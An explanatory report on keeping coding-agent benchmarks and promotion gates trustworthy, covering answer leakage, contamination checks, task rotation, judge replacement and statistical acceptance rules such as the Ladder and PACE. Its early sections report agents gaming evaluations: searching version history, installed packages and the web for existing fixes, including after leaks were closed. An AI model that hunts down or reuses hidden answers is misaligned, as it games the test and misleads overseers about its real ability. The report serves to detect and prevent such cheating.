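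Leaks can distort a comparison between two agents more than they distort either agent's score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points when the agents could access leaked answers and by 6.0 points when they couldn't, so most of the apparent progress came from looking up answers. A promotion gate comparing the two versions would have correctly selected Opus 4.8, but its owner would have expected more than twice the real improvement.

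### Searching after the leak is closed

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model still looked for the answer after Gui closed the leaks. Nine models attempted 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three attempts per task. Gui removed later changes from the version history, blocked the network and let the agents read the code but not edit it.

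The agents usually tried to solve the task themselves first, then searched for the existing fix when they got stuck. They looked for later changes in the project's history, then for deleted changes in its internal storage, and then for a newer copy of the code elsewhere on the machine. In one run, a DeepSeek model working on a timing fault in Linux reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole repository and rewind it, so the fix might still be there. It searched for the fix, tried the network, and then went back to the task.

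Models searched mostly on the hardest tasks. None searched on two of the easiest, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding one missing label to an image format. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, which is crude because a task that every attempt fails would look as easy as one that every attempt solves. The count of searches is also broad, since it includes looking through system folders and installed packages, which programmers often have good reason to do. Gui accepts this explanation for one task, a build failure.

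That task was the only one on which Claude Opus 4.8 did anything Gui counted, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Cursor's audit, in which the same model found the fix on the web in most of its runs. Different instructions might explain it. Jain reports that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, whereas Gui asked only for a plan or a proposed patch. Whatever the reason, a model's good behaviour in one test environment is poor evidence about another. (Gui did not test OpenAI's models, because they did not work with the test software.)

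Gui believes that models learn to search for the answer in training environments where it can be found. This would explain why they keep searching when there is nothing to find, but the experiment did not examine how any of the models were trained.

A clear instruction can stop most shortcut attempts. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual after cleaning the version history. With ordinary instructions, the agents tried a shortcut in 61% to 90% of runs, and blocking the network barely changed that. The researchers then told the agents to write their own solutions and named the forbidden sources, such as the original project's website and memorised fixes, and the share of runs with a shortcut attempt fell to between 9% and 14%. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

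| Model | Network open | Network blocked | Network open, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The instruction lowered the scores by nearly as much as the block did, which suggests that both mainly removed the benefit of looking up answers. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that specific bans work much better than vague warnings. But the attempt rates come from a panel of model judges, which agreed with human reviewers less often when the instruction was given. An agent can also ignore the instruction, so a gate's owner should both give it and close the leaks.

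### A gate built from a company's own pull requests

A company that judges new versions of its coding agent on its own merged pull requests has the same problem. If the online shop turns its discount-code change into a test task, the answer is in the shop's main branch, where every engineer and most agents can read it.

Superconductor, a company that sells custom benchmarks of this kind, had a similar problem. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, by Rajendhran, describes how the company tested 38 combinations of agents and settings on ten of its own pull requests. In 49 of the 339 runs, the agent found the real solution, and in 32 of those it reused the solution directly. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49, though it made only 30 of the runs. One version of it ranked first, then fell to eighth once the leaks were closed. A company that chose its agent from the first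 ranking would have picked one whose score depended partly on finding merged pull requests.

Superconductor's main remedy was to delete all history after the task's starting point and keep the rest. Cursor replaced the whole history with a single snapshot. The shop would probably do better to keep the older history, because engineers use it to find out why code looks the way it does, and a realistic test should allow that. But the shop has to delete later changes from the repository, not just hide them, and then check that nobody can recover them.

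Cleaning the history doesn't remove copies of the fix stored elsewhere. Endor Labs describes an agent that obeyed a ban on searching the history and the web but found the repaired code among the installed files. The shop might have the same problem if it keeps its time-zone code in a shared internal package and the test machine has the latest version. The shop should install the versions that were current before the fix. It also needs to remove any notes that earlier agents left about the fix.

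Blocking the network closes many routes at once. Superconductor blocked only GitHub, where it keeps its code, but Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that its agents turned to GitHub after it had cleaned the local history, and that blocking the site was harder than expected. Cursor allows access only to the services that supply software packages. This may leave a gap, because o3 had used a package manager to install a newer version of a library and read the repaired code. CAISI runs coding tests fully offline, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. If the shop did the same, it would have to install everything a task needs in advance, and the gate couldn't measure how well an agent uses documentation on the web.

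The request may also contain the answer. The audit *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found tasks whose bug reports or comments spelled out the solution. An engineer at the shop may have written "just use the customer's zone in `is_expired`" under the original ticket. Somebody has to read the tickets and remove such remarks without removing information the agent needs.

None of these measures affects what a model learned in training. Keeping the repository private is the best protection against models training on the code, but it fails if the shop later publishes the code or sends it to a model provider whose terms allow training on it. Every agent that works for the shop reads the code, so the shop should check the terms of every provider it uses.

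Public benchmarks can't keep their sources private, so some rely on restrictive licences to deter developers from training on the code. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated* mentions that SWE-Bench Pro uses such licences. OpenAI's questioning found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-Bench Pro is also newer, so the licences may not be the reason. A licence also doesn't stop a developer that ignores it or interprets the law differently. The shop's equivalent is a contract that forbids a provider to train on its code, but the shop would find it hard to detect a breach.

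Canary strings help developers avoid training on a benchmark by accident. A canary string is a long random code that the benchmark's makers put in every file, so that developers can search their training data for it and discard any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and protecting published benchmarks with passwords. But the fixes in SWE-bench Verified also exist in the original projects, forum posts and release notes, which don't carry the string, so a filter could remove every copy of the benchmark and still leave all the answers in the training data.

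A canary string would suit the shop better, because the shop controls most copies of its code. It could put the string in its test tasks and in the source files they come from, so that a careful model developer would discard those files if they leaked. The shop could also ask each new model to complete the string from its first few characters. A correct answer would almost certainly mean a leak. A wrong answer would not prove that the tasks are safe, since the model might have seen the string without memorizing it.

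A data-overlap search looks for the benchmark's text in a model's training data. Theory Delta reports that a search of the training data for StarCoder, an open coding model, found 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The method gives an actual count, but it misses reworded answers and answers translated into another programming language. It also requires access to the training data, which the shop lacks for most models it might buy.

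The shop can compare an agent's patches with its own merged ones instead. Anthropic does this for SWE-bench, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model reads each patch beside the real fix and estimates the probability that the patch came from memory. It gives more weight to identical code and distinctive comments than to similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The method cannot detect an agent that remembers the idea of a fix but writes the code differently. It also provides little evidence about short patches. An agent that repairs the discount codes with the same one-line edit as the shop's engineer may have found the only sensible edit, but if it also reproduces the engineer's misspelled comment, it has almost certainly seen the original.

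## LiveCodeBench and SWE-rebench: replacing the questions

Nobody can remove every copy of an answer once it is public, so rotation by date replaces old tasks with new ones. A benchmark's owner keeps collecting tasks, records the date of each, and scores a model only on those published after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model cannot have memorised fixes that did not exist by then. Older tasks still help detect contamination, which shows up as a much higher score on tasks from before the cutoff.

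### A sudden drop at the cutoff

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) tried this with programming contests. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all on the websites LeetCode and AtCoder, and dated each problem by its contest. They used a model's release date if its developer had not published a training cutoff.

The coding models that DeepSeek released in September 2023 showed the clearest drop. The largest base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023, its stated cutoff. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

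Harder problems could also cause a drop, but GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 had fairly steady scores over the same months, so LeetCode had probably not become much harder. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder also stayed steady, which suggests that the leak mainly involved LeetCode. A steady score is weaker evidence than a drop, because Claude 3's cutoff of August 2023 also fell within the period, and it could have seen the early problems without benefiting noticeably. With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, a leak that raised scores by five points would be too small to detect.

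Jain and colleagues made their main comparisons on the 349 problems published since September 2023. A model trained on data up to June 2024 could have seen all 511 of the original problems, so the benchmark works only as long as somebody keeps adding new ones.

### New bugs from public projects

SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, and Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live apply the same idea to bugs in real software. Both use merged pull requests, as SWE-bench does, but collect them automatically. A program finds fixes that came with new or changed tests, and a language model works out how to install the project as it stood before the fix. The program keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it.

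In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) narrowed about 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 tasks and used 294 of them as the benchmark. They ran 13 models five times each on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% on the earlier tasks to 26.7% on the later ones, while the other 12 models rose by an average of 0.9 points. A leak could produce this pattern, but so could chance, because each period has only a little over 100 tasks.

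The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December 2024 version on SWE-bench Verified, whose answers had leaked. It also scored 2.6 points higher on the January tasks, which predate its release, but 0.6 points lower on those from March and April. Some of its apparent progress may have come from memorized answers, although the differences on the new tasks are within the noise.

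Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, found a much larger gap between old and new tasks. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of their 1,319 newer tasks, with the same settings. They suspect that agents have overfitted to the old benchmark. However, the agent did only about four points better on new tasks from projects that SWE-bench had also used than on those from other projects, so familiarity with those projects explains little of the gap. Its success rate also stayed fairly level across tasks dated from early 2024 to early 2025, with no sign of a drop at a training cutoff. Part of the gap may exist because people had removed many unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while nobody had done so for the new set.

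Both projects have since grown. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks as of June 2026, in monthly sets. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that batches are getting larger, starting with 110 tasks from March to May. The newest scores come from an undated article by TheWinCentral, where GPT-5.5 solves 58.9% of tasks at medium effort and 62.7% at the highest setting. Nebius' *SWE-rebench-V2* is a separate collection of about 32,100 tasks that is not limited to Python.

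Microsoft's team planned to update SWE-bench-Live monthly. By June 2025, the benchmark had 1,565 tasks from 164 projects. In January 2026, the team released a set in several programming languages, which its dataset page lists at 413 tasks. It released a set for Windows in March.

### The same models, a month later

Changing the tasks makes scores from different months hard to compare. AI-Radar and the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard give results for the same models in two successive months:

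| Model or agent | January 2026, 48 tasks | February 2026, 57 tasks | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52.9% | 58.4% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | 13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 20.6 |

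The models did not improve this much in a month; the SWE-rebench team had changed its method as well as its tasks. It removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, began telling agents the names of functions the tests call. Claude Code runs in its own software, so the first two changes probably did not affect it, and it gained the least. This suggests the new method mattered more than easier tasks, but running one model on the February tasks with both methods would have settled the question.

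Even the order of the models changed, with Kimi K2 Thinking beating Kimi K2.5 by 5.9 points in January and trailing it by 1.1 in February. The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6's score a standard error of 0.66 points, but that covers only the variation between runs on the same tasks. With 57 tasks, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 6 points, nearly the gap between first and twentieth place. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, because both get the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

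The newer results for GPT-5.5 are easy to misread for the same reason. According to TheWinCentral, GPT-5.5 solved 51 tasks in all five runs and GPT-5.4 only 39, apparently on the same batch. Even so, GPT-5.5's 58.9% looks like a decline from the 62.8% that GPT-5.4 scored in February.

Keeping old models on the board would make longer comparisons possible, but rerunning them costs money. On SWE-rebench's February board, 63 of the 97 entries have no score.

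### What a recent date does not guarantee

Automatic collection also collects some tests that reject correct solutions, as in SWE-Bench Pro. Badertdinov and colleagues used human labels from SWE-bench Verified to train a model to predict which tests were fair. Its predictions were correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. When it predicted whether bug reports were clear, it was correct 79% of the time, no better than always choosing the more common label.

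Weak tests also get through. At least half of the original SWE-bench-Live tasks have only one test of the fix itself, so a patch that handles only that case could pass.

Using recent tasks does not stop an agent from looking up the fix on the web either. The SWE-rebench team turned off the built-in search in Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no option to turn off search, so the team checked its runs by hand. Without the search tool, an agent can still download the fix from the command line unless the network is blocked.

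SWE-rebench marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release. GPT-5.4's February result is therefore suspect, because the version tested dates from 5 March. The rule is cautious, since training data usually ends well before release. But it depends on knowing which version ran, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. A gate's owner should ask for a fixed version and record it with every score.

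### A rotation scheme for 200 tasks

Suppose the online shop judges new versions of its coding agent on 200 tasks from its own pull requests and replaces the oldest 20 each month. Each task stays in use for ten months, and the shop needs 240 new ones a year. A task that leaks on its first day distorts scores for ten months, and one that leaks at a random time does so for five months on average. Retiring 20 random tasks a month would require as many replacements, but 28% of tasks (0.9¹²) would still be in use after a year.

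If 2% of the intact tasks leak each month, the leaked share eventually cycles between 8.5% just after each replacement and 10.4% just before the next. If no tasks were replaced, it would reach 22% after one year and 52% after three. An agent that solves 60% of intact tasks and every leaked one would gain about 4 points when 10% of the tasks have leaked. Replacing only 10 tasks a month would halve the work but raise the leaked share to about 18%.

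If all 200 tasks leak at once, rotation replaces them slowly. Five months later, half of the tasks in the gate would still be leaked ones. The shop should therefore keep a sealed reserve of tasks that it can swap in immediately.

If 34% of candidate tasks are broken, as OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-Bench Pro, somebody has to review about 364 a year, or seven a week, to find 240 sound ones. SWE-rebench's pipeline turned fewer than 5% of its pull requests into tasks. At that rate, the shop would need about 5,000 pull requests a year, though it should be able to use a larger share because it already knows how to install its own software.

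The comparability problem is easy to avoid for a promotion decision, because the shop can run the candidate and the incumbent on the same 200 tasks. Tracking progress over time takes more care. Suppose the incumbent passes 120 tasks in June, including 12 of the 20 about to be retired, but passes only 6 of the 20 harder tasks that replace them. If its other results stay the same, its score falls from 60% in June to 57% (114 tasks) in July, even though the incumbent hasn't changed.

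Now a candidate passes 120 of the July tasks, six more than the incumbent passed on the same set, though its raw score is no higher than the incumbent's was in June. Adding three points to July's scores puts them on June's scale and raises the candidate's score to 63%.

Each such correction depends on 40 tasks, the 20 that left and the 20 that arrived, and the errors accumulate from one correction to the next. If every monthly correction has an independent standard error of one point, the standard error of the total correction after a year is about 3.5 points (√12). A good check is to save an old version of the agent and run it on the current tasks every few months, for as long as the provider offers the model it uses.

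With results from several agents, the shop can estimate the difficulty of each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* fits a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, to the results of 134 systems on 500 tasks. The probability of a pass is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)),

where θ is the agent's ability and z the task's difficulty. An agent passes half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, and 73% of those one unit easier. The lab fitted the formula to four-fifths of the results. For a random pass and a random failure from the remaining fifth, it gave the pass the higher probability 94% of the time.

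The 180 retained tasks fix the scale, so the shop can place the 20 new ones on it and compare abilities instead of raw scores. The shop can also use the formula to look for leaks, by checking whether an agent has seen the answers when it passes several tasks that are far too hard for it by the formula.

### Replacing the judge as well

Rotating the questions keeps answers fresh but does not make the tasks harder as agents improve. Vals AI stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores had saturated, with a top score of 97% by September 2026. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (RQGM; Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the evaluator during the search. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

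For coding, the evaluator is a model judge that reviews patches alongside the ordinary tests. The search works as follows:

1. It keeps an archive of workspaces. Each holds a coder, a reviewer and a meta-agent that can edit the code of the whole workspace.
2. At each step, it either makes an edited copy of a promising workspace or tries an existing one on a single task. A workspace counts as promising if it and its descendants have a high combined success rate.
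3. Between checkpoints, one frozen reviewer grades every coder's patches. New reviewers meanwhile judge a fixed set of patches with known verdicts, called the anchor.
4. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best score on the anchor takes over. The incumbent stays if there is a tie.
5. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old reviewer and keeps the test results.

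Step 4 is itself a promotion gate, with the reviewer as the candidate. It uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy instead of the raw rate, so a reviewer is unlikely to win through a short run of luck. With *S* right and *F* wrong verdicts, the estimate is a low percentile of the Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution. At the 5th percentile, a reviewer with 9 right out of 10 gets 0.64 and one with 45 right out of 50 gets 0.80, although both were right 90% of the time.

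The old scores had to be erased because, when Iacob and colleagues kept them, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking of the archive (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher). To limit the rescoring this requires, checkpoints get further apart as the search goes on. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, rescoring adds at most 2,000 evaluations to a search of 1,000, whereas rescoring everything after each evaluation would add about 500,000.

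On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, the resulting coder passed 82.1% at low reasoning effort. A similar search with fixed evaluation reached 75.0%, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 68.8% without any search. The lead may come from very few tasks, since 23 and 21 passes out of 28 would give 82.1% and 75.0%. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the coder led by only 71.7% to 69.9%, but its search used fewer tokens.

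These results show that a changing reviewer can help a coder pass more tests. But the main reason to have a reviewer is to improve the code in ways the tests miss, and the results don't show that this happened. Yao and colleagues refuted many passing DeepSWE runs, so blind review by maintainers would be a useful addition.

RQGM can also train reviewers against their predecessors' mistakes. In one experiment, a reviewer accepted AI-written scientific papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The search then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. The coding search did the same with patches, which is riskier because some of the patches the old reviewer accepted were presumably good. A gate's owner should reward rejection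 only for patches that later proved faulty.

### Regressions under a moving standard

When a judge is replaced, an agent can get worse without anyone noticing. Iacob and colleagues raise this objection in a blog post: "Let the target wander and 'improvement' stops meaning anything." Their answer is the anchor, which stays fixed throughout and prevents a reviewer from winning merely by being lenient. They also compare scores from different periods only where a fixed standard exists, such as the coding tests.

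The anchor protects the reviewer's overall accuracy, but two reviewers can be equally accurate and notice different faults. Suppose the shop's old judge insisted on a clear error message for expired codes, while the new one cares more about duplicated code. Each judge grades both the old and the new version of the agent:

| Agent | Accepted by the old judge | Accepted by the new judge |
|---|---|---|
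| Old version | 70% | 50% |
| New version | 62% | 58% |

If the shop erases the old judge's scores and looks only at the new judge's, it sees a gain of 8 points. The old judge's scores show a loss of 8 points, perhaps because the error messages have disappeared. If the shop compared each version's score from the judge in use at the time, it would see a fall from 70% to 58%, which measures neither the gain nor the loss.

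RQGM already saves old outputs so that a new reviewer can grade them. The shop would only need to keep the old judge too, run it on the new version's work at each checkpoint, and have somebody read the changes where the two judges' verdicts differ. Wherever possible, it should also turn each fault a judge catches into an ordinary test that stays in the gate after the judge is replaced.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor ties the reviewer to whatever the labelled examples can measure. For DeepSWE, those examples are public patches, so a model may have seen the verdicts in training. Every new reviewer is also tested on the same patches. The anchor therefore needs fresh examples from time to time. The shop can add them a few at a time, as it does with new tasks, and grade the incumbent judge on both the old and the new set.

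## Self-modifying agents that keep any change which raises the score

Monthly rotation works against slow leaks, but a self-modifying agent can ask the gate for hundreds of verdicts in a weekend. It will keep some changes that scored higher only by luck, and every verdict reveals a little about the hidden tasks. Computer scientists studied this problem in machine-learning competitions a decade ago, and their remedies come with formulas that can be used to estimate how many tasks a gate would need.

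### Propose, score, keep

In *autoresearch* (2026), Karpathy describes the simplest version of the loop. A coding agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. It edits one file, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it otherwise. It can run about 100 experiments a night. The scoring code is in a separate file marked "do not modify". A cautious team would also restore a clean copy of that file before each run.

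Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they made a larger model train 11% faster, which is good evidence that they were real, because the larger model was not used to choose them. Willison describes a similar loop that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used to speed up a parser. It produced 93 commits from about 120 experiments, scored by a test suite and benchmarks. So many changes may have been kept because an untuned parser offers many easy savings, but a team that keeps this large a share of its agent's changes should measure the total gain again on fresh inputs.

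Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply the loop to the agent itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replace the proof with a benchmark:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive that starts with one simple agent. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring.
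2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that passes over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

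The language model stays the same, and only the software around it changes. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

Because of step 4, the Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps some changes that don't raise the score. The score determines which agents get more offspring and which one counts as the best. The best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored below their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both. A team can likewise let its search keep weak versions, since they may lead to better ones, and apply a strict gate only to the version it wants to ship.

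On Polyglot, the other benchmark, the scores from the search overstated the improvement. On the 50 tasks used in the search, the original agent scored 14.0% and the best agent scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the same two agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks, so the gain on the others was probably smaller still. Most of the improvement was real, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, even though that search didn't use Polyglot.

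Step 2 also lets the agent see the tasks it will face again, so it could write advice that fits only those tasks. According to *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026), the open-source coding agent goose compares failed runs with successful ones at this step, and a person decides what general lesson to draw before goose changes anything. One comparison showed that goose had lost its tool for viewing image files, a fault that also affected ordinary users.

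### How luck gets through

Suppose the online shop's agent rewrites its own instructions, and the gate runs the old and new versions on 200 hidden tasks. The rewrite makes the agent no better or worse, but results vary from run to run, so the two versions get different results on ten of the tasks. Each version is equally likely to win each of those ten. The new version scores higher if it wins at least six, and the probability of that is 386/1,024, or 38%. A gate that accepts any increase will therefore keep about 38 of 100 useless changes. It will also keep about 17 of 100 slightly harmful changes if the new version has a 40% chance of winning each of the ten tasks.

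This calculation assumes that the gate runs the incumbent again for every comparison. If it uses the incumbent's stored score instead, each lucky win raises the score that the next candidate must beat, and only about 4 of 100 equally good candidates will set a new record. But after those 100 candidates, the stored score is nearly three points too high, so the gate will usually reject a candidate that is really one point better.

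### What a verdict reveals

Rerunning the tasks averages out the luck in a single run. It does not help when a change happens to suit these 200 tasks, because the change will suit them on every run. The agent can learn from the verdicts which changes suit these tasks, even if it never sees a task.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme example from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 400 lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The combined list gets about 64% on the hidden test but 50% on any new one, because the entrant has learned nothing about the subject.

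The attack requires only knowing whether each list of random answers scored above 50%. A gate that returns only "accept" or "reject" at a fixed threshold would reveal just as much. The false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. A loop that tries many arbitrary code edits and combines the ones that score well by chance works in much the same way, although coding agents don't submit random answers.

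### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only if it clearly beats the best one so far. Let *R* be the lowest error rate announced so far and η the required margin. For a submission with a measured error rate *r*, the rule is:

- If *r* < *R* − η, round *r* to the nearest multiple of η and announce it as the new *R*.
- Otherwise, announce the old *R* again.

If the incumbent fails 40% of the tasks and η is 5 points, a candidate that fails 36% gets the old score back, while one that fails 33% gets a new announced score of 35%. The announced score can improve only about 20 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little. The random-answer attack gains very little because every success makes the next one harder.

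The error in the announced best score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), a bound that grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the worst-case error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

Blum and Hardt's explicit bound requires far more tasks than a small gate has. To keep the announced score within 10 points of the true score after 100 candidates, with 95% confidence and a 5-point margin, the shop would need about 40,000 tasks. If somebody had fixed all 100 candidates before the first test, a standard bound would require about 415. Blum and Hardt's bound requires more because it holds against every possible strategy. Most real loops will do much better than the worst case, but a shop with 200 tasks cannot claim the guarantee.

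A second variant of the Ladder sets the margin from the data, as *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the old and new versions. In the shop's example, the new version must then win seven of the ten differing tasks instead of six, which lowers the chance of keeping a useless change from 38% to 17%. Blum and Hardt applied this variant to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the ranking barely changed.

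Entrants with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that runs 20 self-improving agents in parallel, each with its own incumbent, has the same problem. The company would avoid this by comparing all the agents with one shared incumbent.

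### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, which is to consult the hidden data freely but reveal its score only when it contradicts the visible one. Let *v* be a candidate's score on the visible tasks, *h* its score on the hidden tasks and *T* a threshold. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers as follows:

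- If |*h* − *v*| is greater than *T* plus some random noise, return *h* plus fresh noise and reduce a budget *B* by one.
- Otherwise, return *v*.

With a threshold of 5 points, an agent that passes 70% of the visible tasks and 68% of the hidden ones receives a score of 70%, so it learns only that the two scores roughly agree. An agent that passes 80% and 66% receives the hidden score with noise added, such as 67%, and the budget falls by one. When the budget reaches zero, the gate stops returning scores and the shop needs new hidden tasks. The noise, a technique from differential privacy, prevents an agent from working out the result of any single task.

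The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden tasks *n*, provided that few of the answers use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies the main limit: the number of bad candidates the method can handle grows only in proportion to *n*². For small gates, the constants are a bigger obstacle. With 100 questions and a budget of 10, the explicit condition in the proof requires about 14 million hidden tasks to guarantee answers within 10 points at 95% confidence. A team could use less noise and far fewer tasks, but it would lose the guarantee.

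Thresholdout also assumes that visible and hidden tasks are alike. SpecBench's hidden tests are harder than its visible ones, so almost every program would use up some of the budget, whether or not it had overfitted.

Dwork and colleagues also analyse a gate that returns only yes or no, by counting the possible histories of verdicts. If the gate may accept at most 2 of 100 candidates, about 5,000 histories are possible before the last candidate arrives, and the agent could prepare a different candidate for each. A bad final candidate is therefore at most about 5,000 times as likely to pass as one chosen without any verdicts. To keep its chance of passing below 5%, the test would have to pass a bad candidate on fresh tasks no more than once in 100,000 times. If the gate may accept ten candidates, more than ten trillion histories are possible. A gate that seldom accepts candidates can therefore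 reuse its tests for much longer than one that accepts often.

### PACE: acceptance as a bet

PACE is aimed at luck in individual comparisons. ZayxShawn treats each candidate as a bet that it will beat the incumbent:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task.
2. Ignore the task if both succeed or both fail.
3. Start with a capital *E* of 1. Multiply it by 1 + λ if only the candidate succeeds and by 1 − λ if only the incumbent does.
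4. Accept the candidate as soon as *E* reaches 1/α. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

Here λ is the share of the capital staked on each task and α is the highest acceptable false-accept rate. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a win multiplies the candidate's capital by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the capital must reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a candidate with no losses needs eight wins. A candidate with one loss needs ten, because nine bring the capital to only 19.2.

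If the change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely and the capital stays at 1 on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the capital ever reaching 20 to at most one in 20. This limit holds for any number of checks, so the gate can check the results after each task and stop early. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would increase the error rate.

The table shows the probability that each rule accepts each of three kinds of change when exactly ten of the shop's 200 tasks have differing results.

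| Rule | Harmful (wins 40% of differing tasks) | Useless (wins 50%) | Good (wins 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any increase | 17% | 38% | 97% |
| Ladder, margin set from the data | 5% | 17% | 88% |
| PACE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 17% |

PACE rejects most of the good changes here because ten differing results are too few. With 40 differing results, it would accept more than 90% of them.

More tasks do not always solve the problem. With a stake of 0.5, a loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so a candidate must win at least 63% of the differing tasks for its capital to grow in the long run. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but it has less than an even chance of acceptance however many tasks the gate runs. With a stake of 0.2, that candidate's capital would grow in the long run, though it would need about 150 differing results on average to be accepted. A team that expects small improvements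 should therefore choose both a smaller stake and a larger test set.

### What PACE achieved

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models, with a separate language model proposing one change to their prompts in each round. In the main experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement among many doubtful edits. The gate reused the same 40 mathematics problems, and 120 others were used only to check its decisions. An accepted change counted as a false acceptance if it did not raise the score on those 120.

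Over five runs with each of two models, the simple rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run and used about 18% fewer evaluations. With the smaller model, final accuracy was the same under both rules. With the larger one, accuracy rose by 74 points under PACE and 54 under the simple rule, but the simple rule's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. Much of the benefit came from testing for significance at all, since a paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE.

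In a second experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted about one change in three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. Its reported false rate for the smaller models is 33%, so its record of no false accepts applies only to the main experiment.

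These results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, on mathematics and science questions rather than code. Since the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, a run with 100 useless candidates could still accept five. To keep the risk of accepting any useless candidate in that run below 5%, the threshold would have to rise from 20 to 2,000, which takes 19 straight wins to reach.

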